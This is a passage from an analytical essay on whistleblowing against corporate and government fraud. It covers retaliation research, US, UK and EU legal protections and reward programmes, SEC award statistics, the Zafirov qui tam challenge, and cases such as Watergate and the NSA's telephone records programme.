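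The leader in the running example needs a 25% chance of punishment to be deterred, so a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough only if at least three-quarters of discovered frauds lead to punishment. But the one-in-three estimate covers only companies that committed fraud. Leaders who faced a higher risk of exposure may have decided against fraud, so the average chance of detection for all leaders who consider it could be higher.

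### Retaliation

Dyck and colleagues' sample included only 17 employees who gave their names, all of whom had helped expose large frauds. Of these, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample of 5,138 False Claims Act suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012, and found court documents for 1,926 of them.

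These documents describe how companies treated 897 employees who complained internally before suing. According to the employees, their companies ignored 61% of the complaints, tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. Most of the other files contained no information about the response.

Dey and colleagues write that companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and took no retaliatory action in only 21%. Those percentages are shares of 1,355 answers from 897 employees, who could each report several kinds of retaliation. Both shares are higher when counted by person, with 505 employees (56%) saying they were fired in retaliation and 275 (31%) describing no retaliation.

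These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and plaintiffs have an interest in making the company look as bad as possible. The sample also leaves out people whose managers fixed the problem, since they had little reason to sue. Dey and colleagues cite reviews by two advocacy groups, in which more than half of the people who complained to the groups said their employers had fired them, and over 90% described reprisals or threats. These reviews have a similar bias, because people mostly turn to such groups when they are in trouble.

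The order of events can also be unclear. About 29% of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample had sued for wrongful dismissal. Some may have been fired for complaining internally, while others may have gone public in revenge for a dismissal unrelated to the fraud.

### Careers and income

Dey and colleagues looked up 89 whistleblowers who had worked for public companies on a professional networking site. On average, they found a new job after 1.1 years, or 1.4 years for those below management level. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. The profiles of the rest were too vague to judge. These results may be too optimistic, because someone who never found another professional job has less reason to keep a profile.

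Dey and colleagues then paired 86 of the whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position at the same company. They did not have salary data, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Over the ten years after filing suit, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods with incomes about 8.6% lower than expected from their coworkers' experience. For the average whistleblower, this would be a loss of about $6,500 a year.

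The neighbourhood measure can miss a large loss of income, because someone who loses a well-paid job but keeps the house shows no change unless their neighbours' incomes change. Whistleblowers were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to face a court judgment or a lien (a legal claim on their property) in the first year, which suggests that some ran short of money quickly. Dey and colleagues found no increase in bankruptcy, divorce or criminal records, but without medical data they could not measure depression or anxiety.

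Individual outcomes can differ greatly from the average. Jim Alderson, who exposed billing fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved repeatedly, but eventually won a $70 million settlement. George Galatis, an engineer who raised safety concerns at Northeast Utilities, said he would not do it again.

### Why an average reward is poor insurance

Dey and colleagues compare these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000. They calculated it by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's 20% share. They conclude that rewards seem to compensate whistleblowers for their financial losses.

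This may be right on average, but individual outcomes differ greatly from the average. Suppose an employee earning $50,600, the typical salary that Dey and colleagues use, is out of work for 1.4 years and then earns $6,500 a year less for ten years. The total loss is about $136,000, slightly less than the expected reward. Of 100 such employees, 18 or 19 would receive $760,000 each and end up more than $600,000 ahead, while the other 81 or 82 would receive nothing and be $136,000 worse off.

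Rewards are poor insurance against the losses whistleblowers suffer, because they go only to those whose cases bring in money, and their size depends on the fraud rather than the harm to the whistleblower. An employee can report a real crime, lose a career and get nothing because the evidence was too weak or the company went bankrupt. Even successful whistleblowers wait four years on average for their money, and those who lose their salary have to cover their bills in the meantime. Someone with savings or a working spouse can take this risk more easily than a single parent with a mortgage.

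The $140,000 figure also appears too low as an average. The $3.8 million is the mean across court districts and years, including those with no settlements, so multiplying it by the chance of settlement counts the failures twice. The 5,138 suits brought in $18.3 billion, or $3.6 million each, and 20% of that is about $710,000 per suit. The higher average makes suing more attractive, but it doesn't help most of the people who lose. The money was also very unevenly spread, with suits filed in 2003 making up 5% of the total but producing 23% of the settlement money.

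These averages also don't show how a particular subordinate weighs the risks and rewards of reporting, which is what a leader needs to know. Large rewards may persuade a few people who are confident of their evidence to report, while their more cautious colleagues stay as quiet as before.

### Whether larger rewards bring more reports, or better ones

Dey and colleagues used three appeals court rulings to test whether people respond to larger rewards. In 1994, the court covering California and other western states ruled that the government could not block a settlement in a case it had not joined, which gave whistleblowers more bargaining power. In 2002, another court let whistleblowers recover more than they had claimed in their first complaint. In 2007, a third upheld penalties far larger than the damage. Each ruling bound only the courts in its own region, so Dey and colleagues could compare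 those courts with others before and after the ruling.

The number of suits rose by 6.9% in the affected districts, or about one extra suit every five years in the average district, which received 2.9 suits a year. This estimate was only weakly significant. The government investigated for 36.5% longer. The share of suits that it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 18% for each.

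If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims, settlements should have become less common, but they did not. This is evidence against the large number of bad tips that Casey and Niblett feared, though they expected qui tam suits to be less vulnerable to this problem. The rulings provide no evidence about what would happen if larger rewards were available for confidential tips that are easy to submit.

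The evidence on the quality of suits is also weaker than it looks, because the study averages outcomes for each district and year and appears to count districts without suits as zero. If a ruling attracts one ordinary suit to a district that would otherwise have had none, the average length of investigation there rises even though the quality of suits has not changed. The same effect could explain some of the increase in settlements.

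About 54% of the employees had complained internally before suing, and the rulings did not measurably change that share, though companies often worry that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government. Of the suits by employees who complained internally first, 25% settled, compared with 31% of suits by employees who went straight to the authorities, so complaining internally first was not a sign of a stronger case.

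### What the reports achieve

Most False Claims Act suits recover no money, but reports can also affect how severely the authorities punish a fraud. According to Dey and colleagues, Call and co-authors found in 2018 that companies paid higher penalties and guilty executives received longer prison sentences in financial misrepresentation cases involving whistleblowers. Prison matters especially to leaders because they can't pass a sentence on to shareholders. Part of the link between whistleblowing and harsher punishment may exist because serious frauds upset more employees and leave more evidence, and so would have been punished more harshly anyway.

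In ACFE's cases, which include frauds found by means other than reports, employers dismissed 68% of the offenders and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Of those referrals, 72% ended in a conviction. Junior staff who steal from a company are easier to punish than the people who run it, so a chief executive is probably less likely to face these consequences.

Tips often come late. The median fraud uncovered by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with six months for one found by surveillance or monitoring. In organisations with a hotline or similar channel, the median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in organisations without one. But organisations that set up hotlines may also have better accountants and stricter managers, so the hotlines may not account for the whole difference.

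Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, so a busy hotline need not mean that a company is dishonest. Staff may report more where they trust managers to act, and managers can then fix problems before they reach a court. This finding does not show that an internal hotline restrains a criminal chief executive, who may be able to find out who called.

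### What moves people to report

Incentives to report wrongdoing can only work on people who have access to evidence of it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a group with direct access to inside information was 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a given fraud than one without it. This difference disappeared when they gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because journalists and investors are willing to spend more time on a big story.

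Financial rewards also appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often bring qui tam suits, employees revealed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or staff brought to light, compared with 14% in other industries. The health care figure implies only about seven cases out of 17, but the difference was statistically significant. Regulation alone did not explain the gap, which remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for differences in company hierarchy. Health care also did not have a larger share of frivolous suits.

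Whistleblowers with no legal right to a reward can find it hard to sell what they know about a fraud. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit by betting against its shares but stopped when he realised that this broke insider trading rules. He then approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but the only offer he got was a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

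Fear of prosecution, like the prospect of a reward, can lead employees to report. Avoiding legal liability seemed to be a motive for 35% of the named employees. One was Weston Smith, a senior executive at the health care company HealthSouth, who still received a 27-month sentence. Leaders who make their subordinates accomplices may therefore give them a reason to confess as well as to keep quiet.

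The evidence on protection is mixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies from dismissal for reporting fraud, but the share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. Dyck and colleagues take this as a sign that the protection had no effect. The drop is weak evidence of that, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% at the same time, so employees' share could have fallen even if they revealed as many frauds as before.

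Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, found a clearer response to unemployment benefits. When states made these benefits more generous, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Benefits provide income while someone looks for work, whereas a right to reinstatement may take years to enforce and is useless if the fraud has bankrupted the company. Accusing a chief executive is different from complaining about safety, but employees considering either have much the same fear of losing their income.

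Staying anonymous reduces the risk of retaliation. Dyck and colleagues could not identify the employee in 37% of the cases that employees revealed. (They also give a figure of 45%, but 37% fits their count of named employees.) In ACFE's survey, 14% of tips were anonymous. Most people who gave a tip evidently accepted that somebody would know who they were, but the survey does not include people who stayed silent because they had no safe way to report anonymously.

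People also need to believe that somebody will act. Dey and colleagues found that only 2% of the internal reports in the lawsuits they studied went through a hotline, while 38% went to top management and 34% to a direct supervisor. Hotlines may have resolved other complaints before they reached court. But when Soltes tested reporting channels at 250 companies for a 2020 study, 20% had obstacles such as wrong telephone numbers or broken websites.

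Many whistleblowers go outside the company after it has failed to respond. Dey and colleagues cite a 2010 study of fraud suits against drug companies, in which Kesselheim and co-authors found that nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally and few had set out to sue. An honest chief executive can prevent such a lawsuit by investigating the complaint and ending the fraud, but one who is running the fraud must either give it up or keep the employee quiet.

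## Legal protections and reward programmes, and how they have performed

Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year at a listed company that sells medical equipment. The accountant learns that the chief executive has had staff bill a public health programme for $10 million of equipment the company never delivered, and that the published accounts count the money as revenue. The accountant tells the finance director and loses their job a month later. Depending on where this happens, the accountant may be able to claim compensation, use a reporting channel that the law requires the company to provide, or seek a government reward for the information.

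### Compensation for retaliation

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies and their contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or certain related crimes. They can report to a supervisor (such as a finance director), a federal agency or Congress. The Act generally does not protect leaks to newspapers.

The accountant has 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but need not show that it was the main reason or that the company meant to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the accountant can take the claim to federal court. An accountant who wins gets their job back,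 lost pay with interest, and legal costs. After 1.4 years out of work, the lost pay would be $112,000.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a crime, another breach of the law or a danger to health or the environment, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. That belief is enough to protect a report to the employer. A worker who goes to a regulator must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, and the conditions for going to the press are stricter still. Claims under the Act go to an employment tribunal, which can award compensation without an upper limit. The deadline for claims was three months for many years, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six.

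In Britain, the employer usually has to show why it dismissed someone, though an employee with short service has to prove the case. Either way, a claim over dismissal succeeds only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for it. If the company was cutting jobs anyway and the report only decided whose job went, the accountant would probably win under Sarbanes-Oxley but might lose under British law.

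Few American claimants have won. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Moberly blamed officials for reading the law too narrowly and misapplying the burden of proof. The figures are old and exclude settlements, which may have resolved the stronger claims.

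Even a good claim can take many years to resolve. In 2012, the Swiss bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist who had complained of pressure to slant reports. A jury found for Murray in 2017, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblowers need not prove an intent to retaliate. A year later, an appeals court ordered a new trial because of flawed jury instructions.

Compensation does little to deter the chief executive directly, because the company pays it and $112,000 is small beside a $10 million fraud. The judge also has to decide why the accountant lost the job, and may not need to find out whether the bills were false. These laws deter fraud mainly if they make employees more willing to report it, and a 3.6% success rate is unlikely to reassure many of them.

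### A duty to provide channels

European Union Directive 2019/1937 requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up a confidential reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what it has done. Governments must also set up external channels with a similar deadline, which they can extend to six months in justified cases.

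The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group than the American and British laws do, including shareholders, volunteers, suppliers and job applicants. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and it must concern certain areas of EU law, such as public procurement, product safety and financial services. National governments can add other areas. Whistleblowers may go to the authorities without first reporting to the company. If they go to the press, they are protected mainly when earlier reports brought no proper response, when the public is in imminent danger, or when the authorities seem likely to conceal the evidence or collude with the offender.

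The accountant also has a lighter burden of proof. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had other good reasons. National law sets the compensation and penalties for retaliation, and the directive sets no deadline for the court case.

Most enforcement so far has been against governments that missed the December 2021 deadline for passing the necessary laws. In April 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €7 million plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it imposed penalties on Germany, Czechia, Hungary, Estonia and Luxembourg. Germany's was by far the largest, at €34 million. The European Commission reported in July 2024 that every member state had put the main provisions into national law, but that several states' laws had gaps, including in the kinds of wrongdoing covered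 and the penalties for retaliation.

Those cases show that countries across the EU have enacted the law, but not how many companies answer reports on time or whether executives fear the channels. A company can meet every deadline by replying that it found nothing wrong. If the chief executive chose the person who runs the channel, the right to go directly to an outside authority is more useful to the accountant than the channel.

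### Payment for information

Under the US False Claims Act, the accountant can sue the company on the government's behalf over the false bills. Almost anyone with inside knowledge can bring such a qui tam suit, but usually only the first person to file can collect a reward. Anyone convicted of taking part in the fraud cannot receive one. The accountant needs a lawyer and must describe the fraud in detail.

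The complaint goes to a federal court and the Justice Department, and stays secret from the company for at least 60 days while the department investigates. Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. United States* that the court can extend this period, and that the whistleblower can carry on alone if the department declines to join. Either way, they must show that the fraud more likely than not happened. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. If the government joins and the company settles for $20 million, the accountant receives 15% to 25%, or $3 million to $5 million. The share is 25% to 30% if the accountant wins without the government's help. In the court records described earlier, successful whistleblowers waited about four years on average.

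The Justice Department reported a record 1,297 new qui tam suits in fiscal 2025 and more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act. The total includes judgments that defendants were still appealing, so the government may not collect all of it.

The accountant can also report the false accounts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by filing a form instead of a lawsuit, and the commission has to prove the fraud. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), informants must volunteer original information to qualify for the 10% to 30% share of the penalty, or $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million penalty. The commission refuses claims from people who came forward only after it asked them about the matter, who passed on what others had found out, or whose tips its investigators never used.

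Whom people report to first also matters. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. In September 2026, a federal appeals court held that he was not entitled to an award. The accountant would do better to contact the SEC before the press.

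### What the SEC has paid

The SEC's whistleblower awards fell steeply after 2023 and partly recovered in fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The 2023 figures are from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*; the 2024 figures are from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024); and the latest figures are from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, which summarises the commission's November 2026 report.

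| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few large awards account for most of these totals. According to Wang, the SEC had awarded $88 million in fiscal year 2026 by early August, nearly 90% of it to three people. Fourteen others had each received less than $500,000. The remaining $70 million or so came in the last eight weeks of the fiscal year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the commission refused all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025.

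The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, runs a separate and smaller programme, though its awards can be larger on average. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reports a total that matches the SEC's for 2026 but comes from only 15 awards.

In fiscal 2025, the SEC refused 275 claimants and made 48 awards, so about one decision in seven was favourable. This rate does not measure an employee's chance of being rewarded for a good tip. Many of the refused claimants had contributed nothing to the case they wanted a share of. On the other hand, most people who send a tip never get to apply, because no large penalty follows.

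The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people who had also sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips in 2024. Excluding their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000, even though awards fell by three-quarters. Potential informants may not follow award totals closely, or may expect them to recover. The rise could also reflect more fraud, or more suspicion of it. The most common complaints were about market manipulation and fraudulent investment offers. Only 11% concerned company accounts and disclosures, the category that would include the accountant's report.

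Awards are a poor measure of the current threat to leaders because they come years after the tips. Payment can also lag behind the award. The SEC paid out $170 million in fiscal 2025, far more than it awarded that year, because it was still paying earlier awards. The fund that pays for awards, which is financed by offenders' penalties, held $319 million at the end of the year, so the fall in awards was not due to a lack of money.

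Stephen Kohn, the chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, blames small awards and "overly technical denials". He told Wang that large awards are needed to attract senior executives, who know the most and have the most to lose. This is plausible, although his organisation campaigns for whistleblowers. But the SEC cannot pay less than 10% of the money collected, and since 2020 it has normally paid the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower. The fall in the average award from $5.4 million to $1.3 million is therefore probably due more to smaller penalties than to the SEC paying out a smaller share of them.

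### A reward when prosecutors bring charges

On 20 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to criminal charges. According to the Justice Department (2026), most existing programmes pay only after a case and any appeals are over. Whistleblowers who receive the early payment can still qualify for a larger reward if the case later brings in a large sum.

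The new programme covers health care fraud, as well as fraud against benefits and programmes run by eight federal bodies, including the Small Business Administration and the departments that handle veterans' affairs, housing and student aid. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page lists hospices, home health care and day care among the priorities. Informants must volunteer original information in writing, tell the whole truth and cooperate fully.

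The accountant's tip about false health care bills would qualify, but the $30,000 payment would cover only about a quarter of the $112,000 in lost pay. It would matter more to a billing clerk at a small hospice, where the fraud may be too small to interest a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings. Because the payment depends on charges being brought, it gives little encouragement to people with only a rumour, since someone with a 10% chance of being right would receive at most $3,000 on average.

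The new programme excludes anyone who actively took part in the fraud. This keeps criminals from profiting but also loses some of the best witnesses. The accountant may have entered the false sales in the ledger before realising what they were, and might reasonably worry that prosecutors would call that participation. The SEC is more lenient. In fiscal 2025 it reduced four awards because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still paid them. The laboratory experiments on cartels suggest that a leader has more to fear from accomplices who can gain by confessing, so the exclusion may weaken the new programme's deterrent effect.

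Payment at the charging stage also has a drawback in court, because the defence can tell the jury that a witness received money before anyone had proved a crime. The defence can make a similar point, though, about a witness who stands to gain millions from a conviction. It is too early to know how many tips the programme will attract.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

The False Claims Act has survived its latest constitutional challenge for now, despite a 2024 ruling against qui tam suits, which private people bring on behalf of the United States. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued an employer and other defendants, alleging that they had misrepresented patients' conditions to get more money from Medicare. The government did not join the suit. After several years of litigation, the defendants argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. As the Constitutional Accountability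 Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* recounts, a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that a person who sues on behalf of the United States is an officer of the United States, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that several other appeals courts had reached the same conclusion more than 20 years earlier. The court reasoned that a whistleblower who sues has a personal role and holds no public office. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, the court also pointed out that whistleblowers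 who refuse to continue lose only their chance of a reward, and that nobody except the Attorney General can take over from them.

The court left two questions for the Florida judge, which Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026) describes. The Take Care Clause requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully carried out, and the defendants argue that the president has too little control over private people who enforce them. They also argue that the Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president alone, so Congress cannot share it with whistleblowers. The judge could strike down the qui tam provisions again on either ground.

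For now, qui tam enforcement continues as it has for decades (Holland & Knight, 2026). But Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* reports that three Supreme Court justices have encouraged challenges, and that a $1.64 billion qui tam verdict is on appeal in another circuit. If the challengers win, the government could still sue over fraud and pay for tips, but whistleblowers could not pursue cases the government declined. A company that overbills today may face a suit several years from now, so doubt about the law's future can weaken deterrence before any court strikes it down.

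### The dispute over rewards

After reviewing the American programmes in 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England told Parliament that they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Better evidence has appeared since then, including the studies of company accounts described earlier. In November 2025, Britain's tax authority began offering informants 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

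One objection to rewards is that they attract weak claims. When appeals court rulings raised qui tam rewards, the share of suits that settled did not fall, but this may not apply to tips, which cost far less to file than lawsuits. The SEC's two most prolific informants show how easy it is to submit tips in bulk. Their tips are easy to spot, and sorting the other 15,000 is probably harder. The commission can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025, but this does not deter people who send bad tips without seeking an award.

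Companies also object that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels, so that an honest manager learns of a problem only when investigators arrive. To discourage this, the SEC treats employees who report internally and then come to it within 120 days as having reported on the earlier date, and it can raise their award for reporting internally. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation, which includes double back pay, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An accountant who tells the finance director first and is fired before contacting the SEC has only the weaker Sarbanes-Oxley claim. A well-advised employee would therefore report to the SEC before speaking to anyone at the company.

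Sometimes bypassing the company is the right choice. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026) describes a chief compliance officer who reported an ongoing investment scheme directly to the SEC. Compliance officers normally cannot claim awards, because their job is to deal with such problems inside the company. The SEC made an exception and granted the full 30% because the officer reasonably believed that investors would otherwise lose a lot of money.

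A stronger objection is that awards may encourage informants to delay. An award is a percentage of the penalty, and the penalty usually grows with the fraud, so an informant may gain by waiting. Suppose a report today would lead to a $10 million penalty and a 30% award, worth $3 million. A year later the penalty would be $16 million. Even if the SEC cut the award to 20% for the delay, the informant would receive $3.2 million. But a 10% chance that a colleague will report first would reduce the expected award to about $2.9 million, less than the informant would get by reporting today. Competition between informants may therefore discourage delay as much as the SEC's reductions do, but it is weakest in the small, closed groups that leaders prefer for their crimes.

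The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025. In July 2026, it awarded about $3.5 million to someone who had waited at least 27 months, including about a year after hiring a lawyer and learning of the programme. Outsiders cannot tell whether that person was waiting for a bigger penalty or was afraid. The Justice Department's early payment gives less reason to wait, because it is capped at $30,000 however large the fraud becomes.

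None of these objections justifies abolishing rewards when the suspects are senior leaders. Internal channels are least useful against the people who control them, and steeper cuts to awards for late reports can reduce the delay problem. The objection about weak claims deserves the most attention, because the benefit of extra tips depends on having enough investigators to check them.

### Why the enforcer has to act

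The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). That was 22% fewer actions than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) reports that the commission had lost 17% of its staff during fiscal 2025.

Such a decline can cancel the effect of a generous reward. The leader from earlier sections is deterred only if the chance of punishment exceeds 25%. If an insider is 80% likely to report and 35% of reports lead to punishment, the chance is 28% and the leader obeys the law. If the agency then punishes 22% fewer of the people reported to it, the chance falls to about 22% and the leader is no longer deterred. Even if the insider were certain to report, the chance would rise only to 27%.

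An agency that brings fewer cases may deter as much as before if it has dropped minor ones to concentrate on serious ones. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that there are better measures of enforcement than counts of cases and penalties. Two-thirds of the commission's new standalone cases included charges against at least one individual, and leaders probably fear being charged themselves more than a fine on the company. Still, a chief executive who reads that the agency has fewer staff and brings fewer cases may well conclude that the risk has fallen.

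The SEC also has to collect money from the offender before it pays a whistleblower. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected anything.

Legal protections and reward programmes differ in what an employee can do when the responsible agency does not act. A whistleblower who has sent a tip to the SEC cannot force it to investigate and cannot sue the offender in its place. An employee with a retaliation claim can get a ruling from a judge, but the ruling may not address the fraud. Only a qui tam suit lets a private person pursue the fraud itself after officials have declined to.

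The government can still end such a suit. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, challenged the trials' scientific integrity in a qui tam suit. The Justice Department at first declined to join, then stepped in to have the case dismissed. It argued that the claims had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be expensive to litigate. On 13 November 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Willett wrote in the court's opinion that the claims are the government's to control, even when a private citizen brings them.

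The government needs some power to have whistleblowers' suits dismissed, or one badly founded suit could tie up an agency for years. This power is also the best answer to the argument that the president has too little control over whistleblowers who sue. But greater presidential control also makes these suits less of a threat to the president's allies. Judges must hold a hearing before they dismiss a case at the government's request, but under a 2023 Supreme Court decision they should refuse only in exceptional circumstances.

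A company's chief executive rarely has that kind of influence over prosecutors, though a large donor or an important military supplier might. When a leader does control the enforcer, higher rewards and stronger protections can do harm, because they encourage employees to identify themselves to the leader's allies. The accountant would then need to report to someone the leader cannot dismiss or instruct, such as an attorney general in a state with its own False Claims Act, a foreign regulator or a newspaper.

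## Disclosure and illegal conduct by governments

The head of a government can obstruct a whistleblower in ways that a company's chief executive cannot. Classifying a document can make it a crime to show it to a newspaper. A president may direct the prosecutors who would bring charges and dismiss the inspectors who would examine the complaint. Government lawyers can approve a plan in advance, which helps everyone involved argue later that they acted in good faith. Judges may disagree for years about whether the plan was illegal, so an official who discloses it may not know whether they are exposing a crime or betraying a lawful secret.

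### Watergate

On 17 June 1972, police caught five men breaking into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. They were working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. No evidence has shown that Nixon ordered the break-in, but he joined the cover-up within a week. On 23 June his taping system recorded him agreeing that the CIA should ask the FBI to hold back its investigation, on the false ground that the investigation might expose secret operations. This delayed part of the FBI's work for about two weeks, until its acting director asked for a written request and the CIA's deputy director refused to provide one.

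The cover-up needed many helpers, and Nixon's aides secretly paid the burglars and their supervisors more than $400,000. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, was guiding Bob Woodward of the *Washington Post*. That October, the White House chief of staff told Nixon that Felt was leaking but warned against punishing him: "If we move on him, he'll go out and unload everything." Fear of further disclosure protected Felt from immediate retaliation, but it did not end the cover-up.

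Nixon won 49 states the next month, so the newspaper stories had not hurt him much. The cover-up collapsed when accomplices began to confess. In March 1973 James McCord, one of the burglars, who was facing a long sentence, wrote to the judge that witnesses had lied and defendants were under pressure to stay silent. In April John Dean, the White House counsel who had helped run the cover-up, started talking to prosecutors. In July another aide told Senate investigators about the tapes.

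In October, Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, who was demanding the tapes. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor. In July 1974, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, and he resigned two weeks later. His successor pardoned him, but several of his closest aides went to prison.

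### The NSA's telephone records

After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk without court orders. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. The White House told very few people. According to a 2009 report by five inspectors general, John Yoo was for more than a year and a half the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew of the programme, and he wrote the opinions that declared it lawful. Jack Goldsmith, who took over that office in 2003, later wrote that even the NSA's lawyers had not been allowed to see the legal analysis.

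A partial disclosure changed the legal basis of the NSA's telephone records programme but did not end the programme. In December 2005, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants. According to an internal NSA history, one telephone company then became reluctant to hand over records unless legally compelled. The government needed the company's help, so in May 2006 it obtained an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, and the collection continued.

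By 2013, many judges, members of Congress, NSA staff and company employees knew of the programme, but none could lawfully describe it to the public. That March, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue but could not say why. Three months later the *Guardian* published one of the documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had given to journalists, a court order to the telephone company Verizon.

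Officials could then no longer confine the dispute over the programme's legality to a secret court. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded by three votes to two in 2014 that the law did not authorise the programme. It also found no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised the collection, although at least 14 judges of the secret court had approved it. Congress ended the bulk collection that year. But in 2018 and 2024 it renewed another programme that Snowden had revealed, which collects foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants.

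Prosecutors charged Snowden, who has lived in Russia ever since, but no senior official faced charges over the telephone records. In Becker's terms, the legal opinions and court orders had reduced the loss that officials could expect if someone exposed the programme, so even a high probability of detection might not have deterred them.

### The Ukraine complaint

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Donald Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, and Biden's son. Trump was holding back $391 million in military aid at the time. About a dozen officials heard the call. One of them, Alexander Vindman, took his concerns to the National Security Council's lawyers. Another, Tim Morrison, later testified that he saw nothing illegal in the call but feared a leak, and recommended restricting access to the record. The record ended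 up on a server for highly classified material, which Morrison understood to be a mistake.

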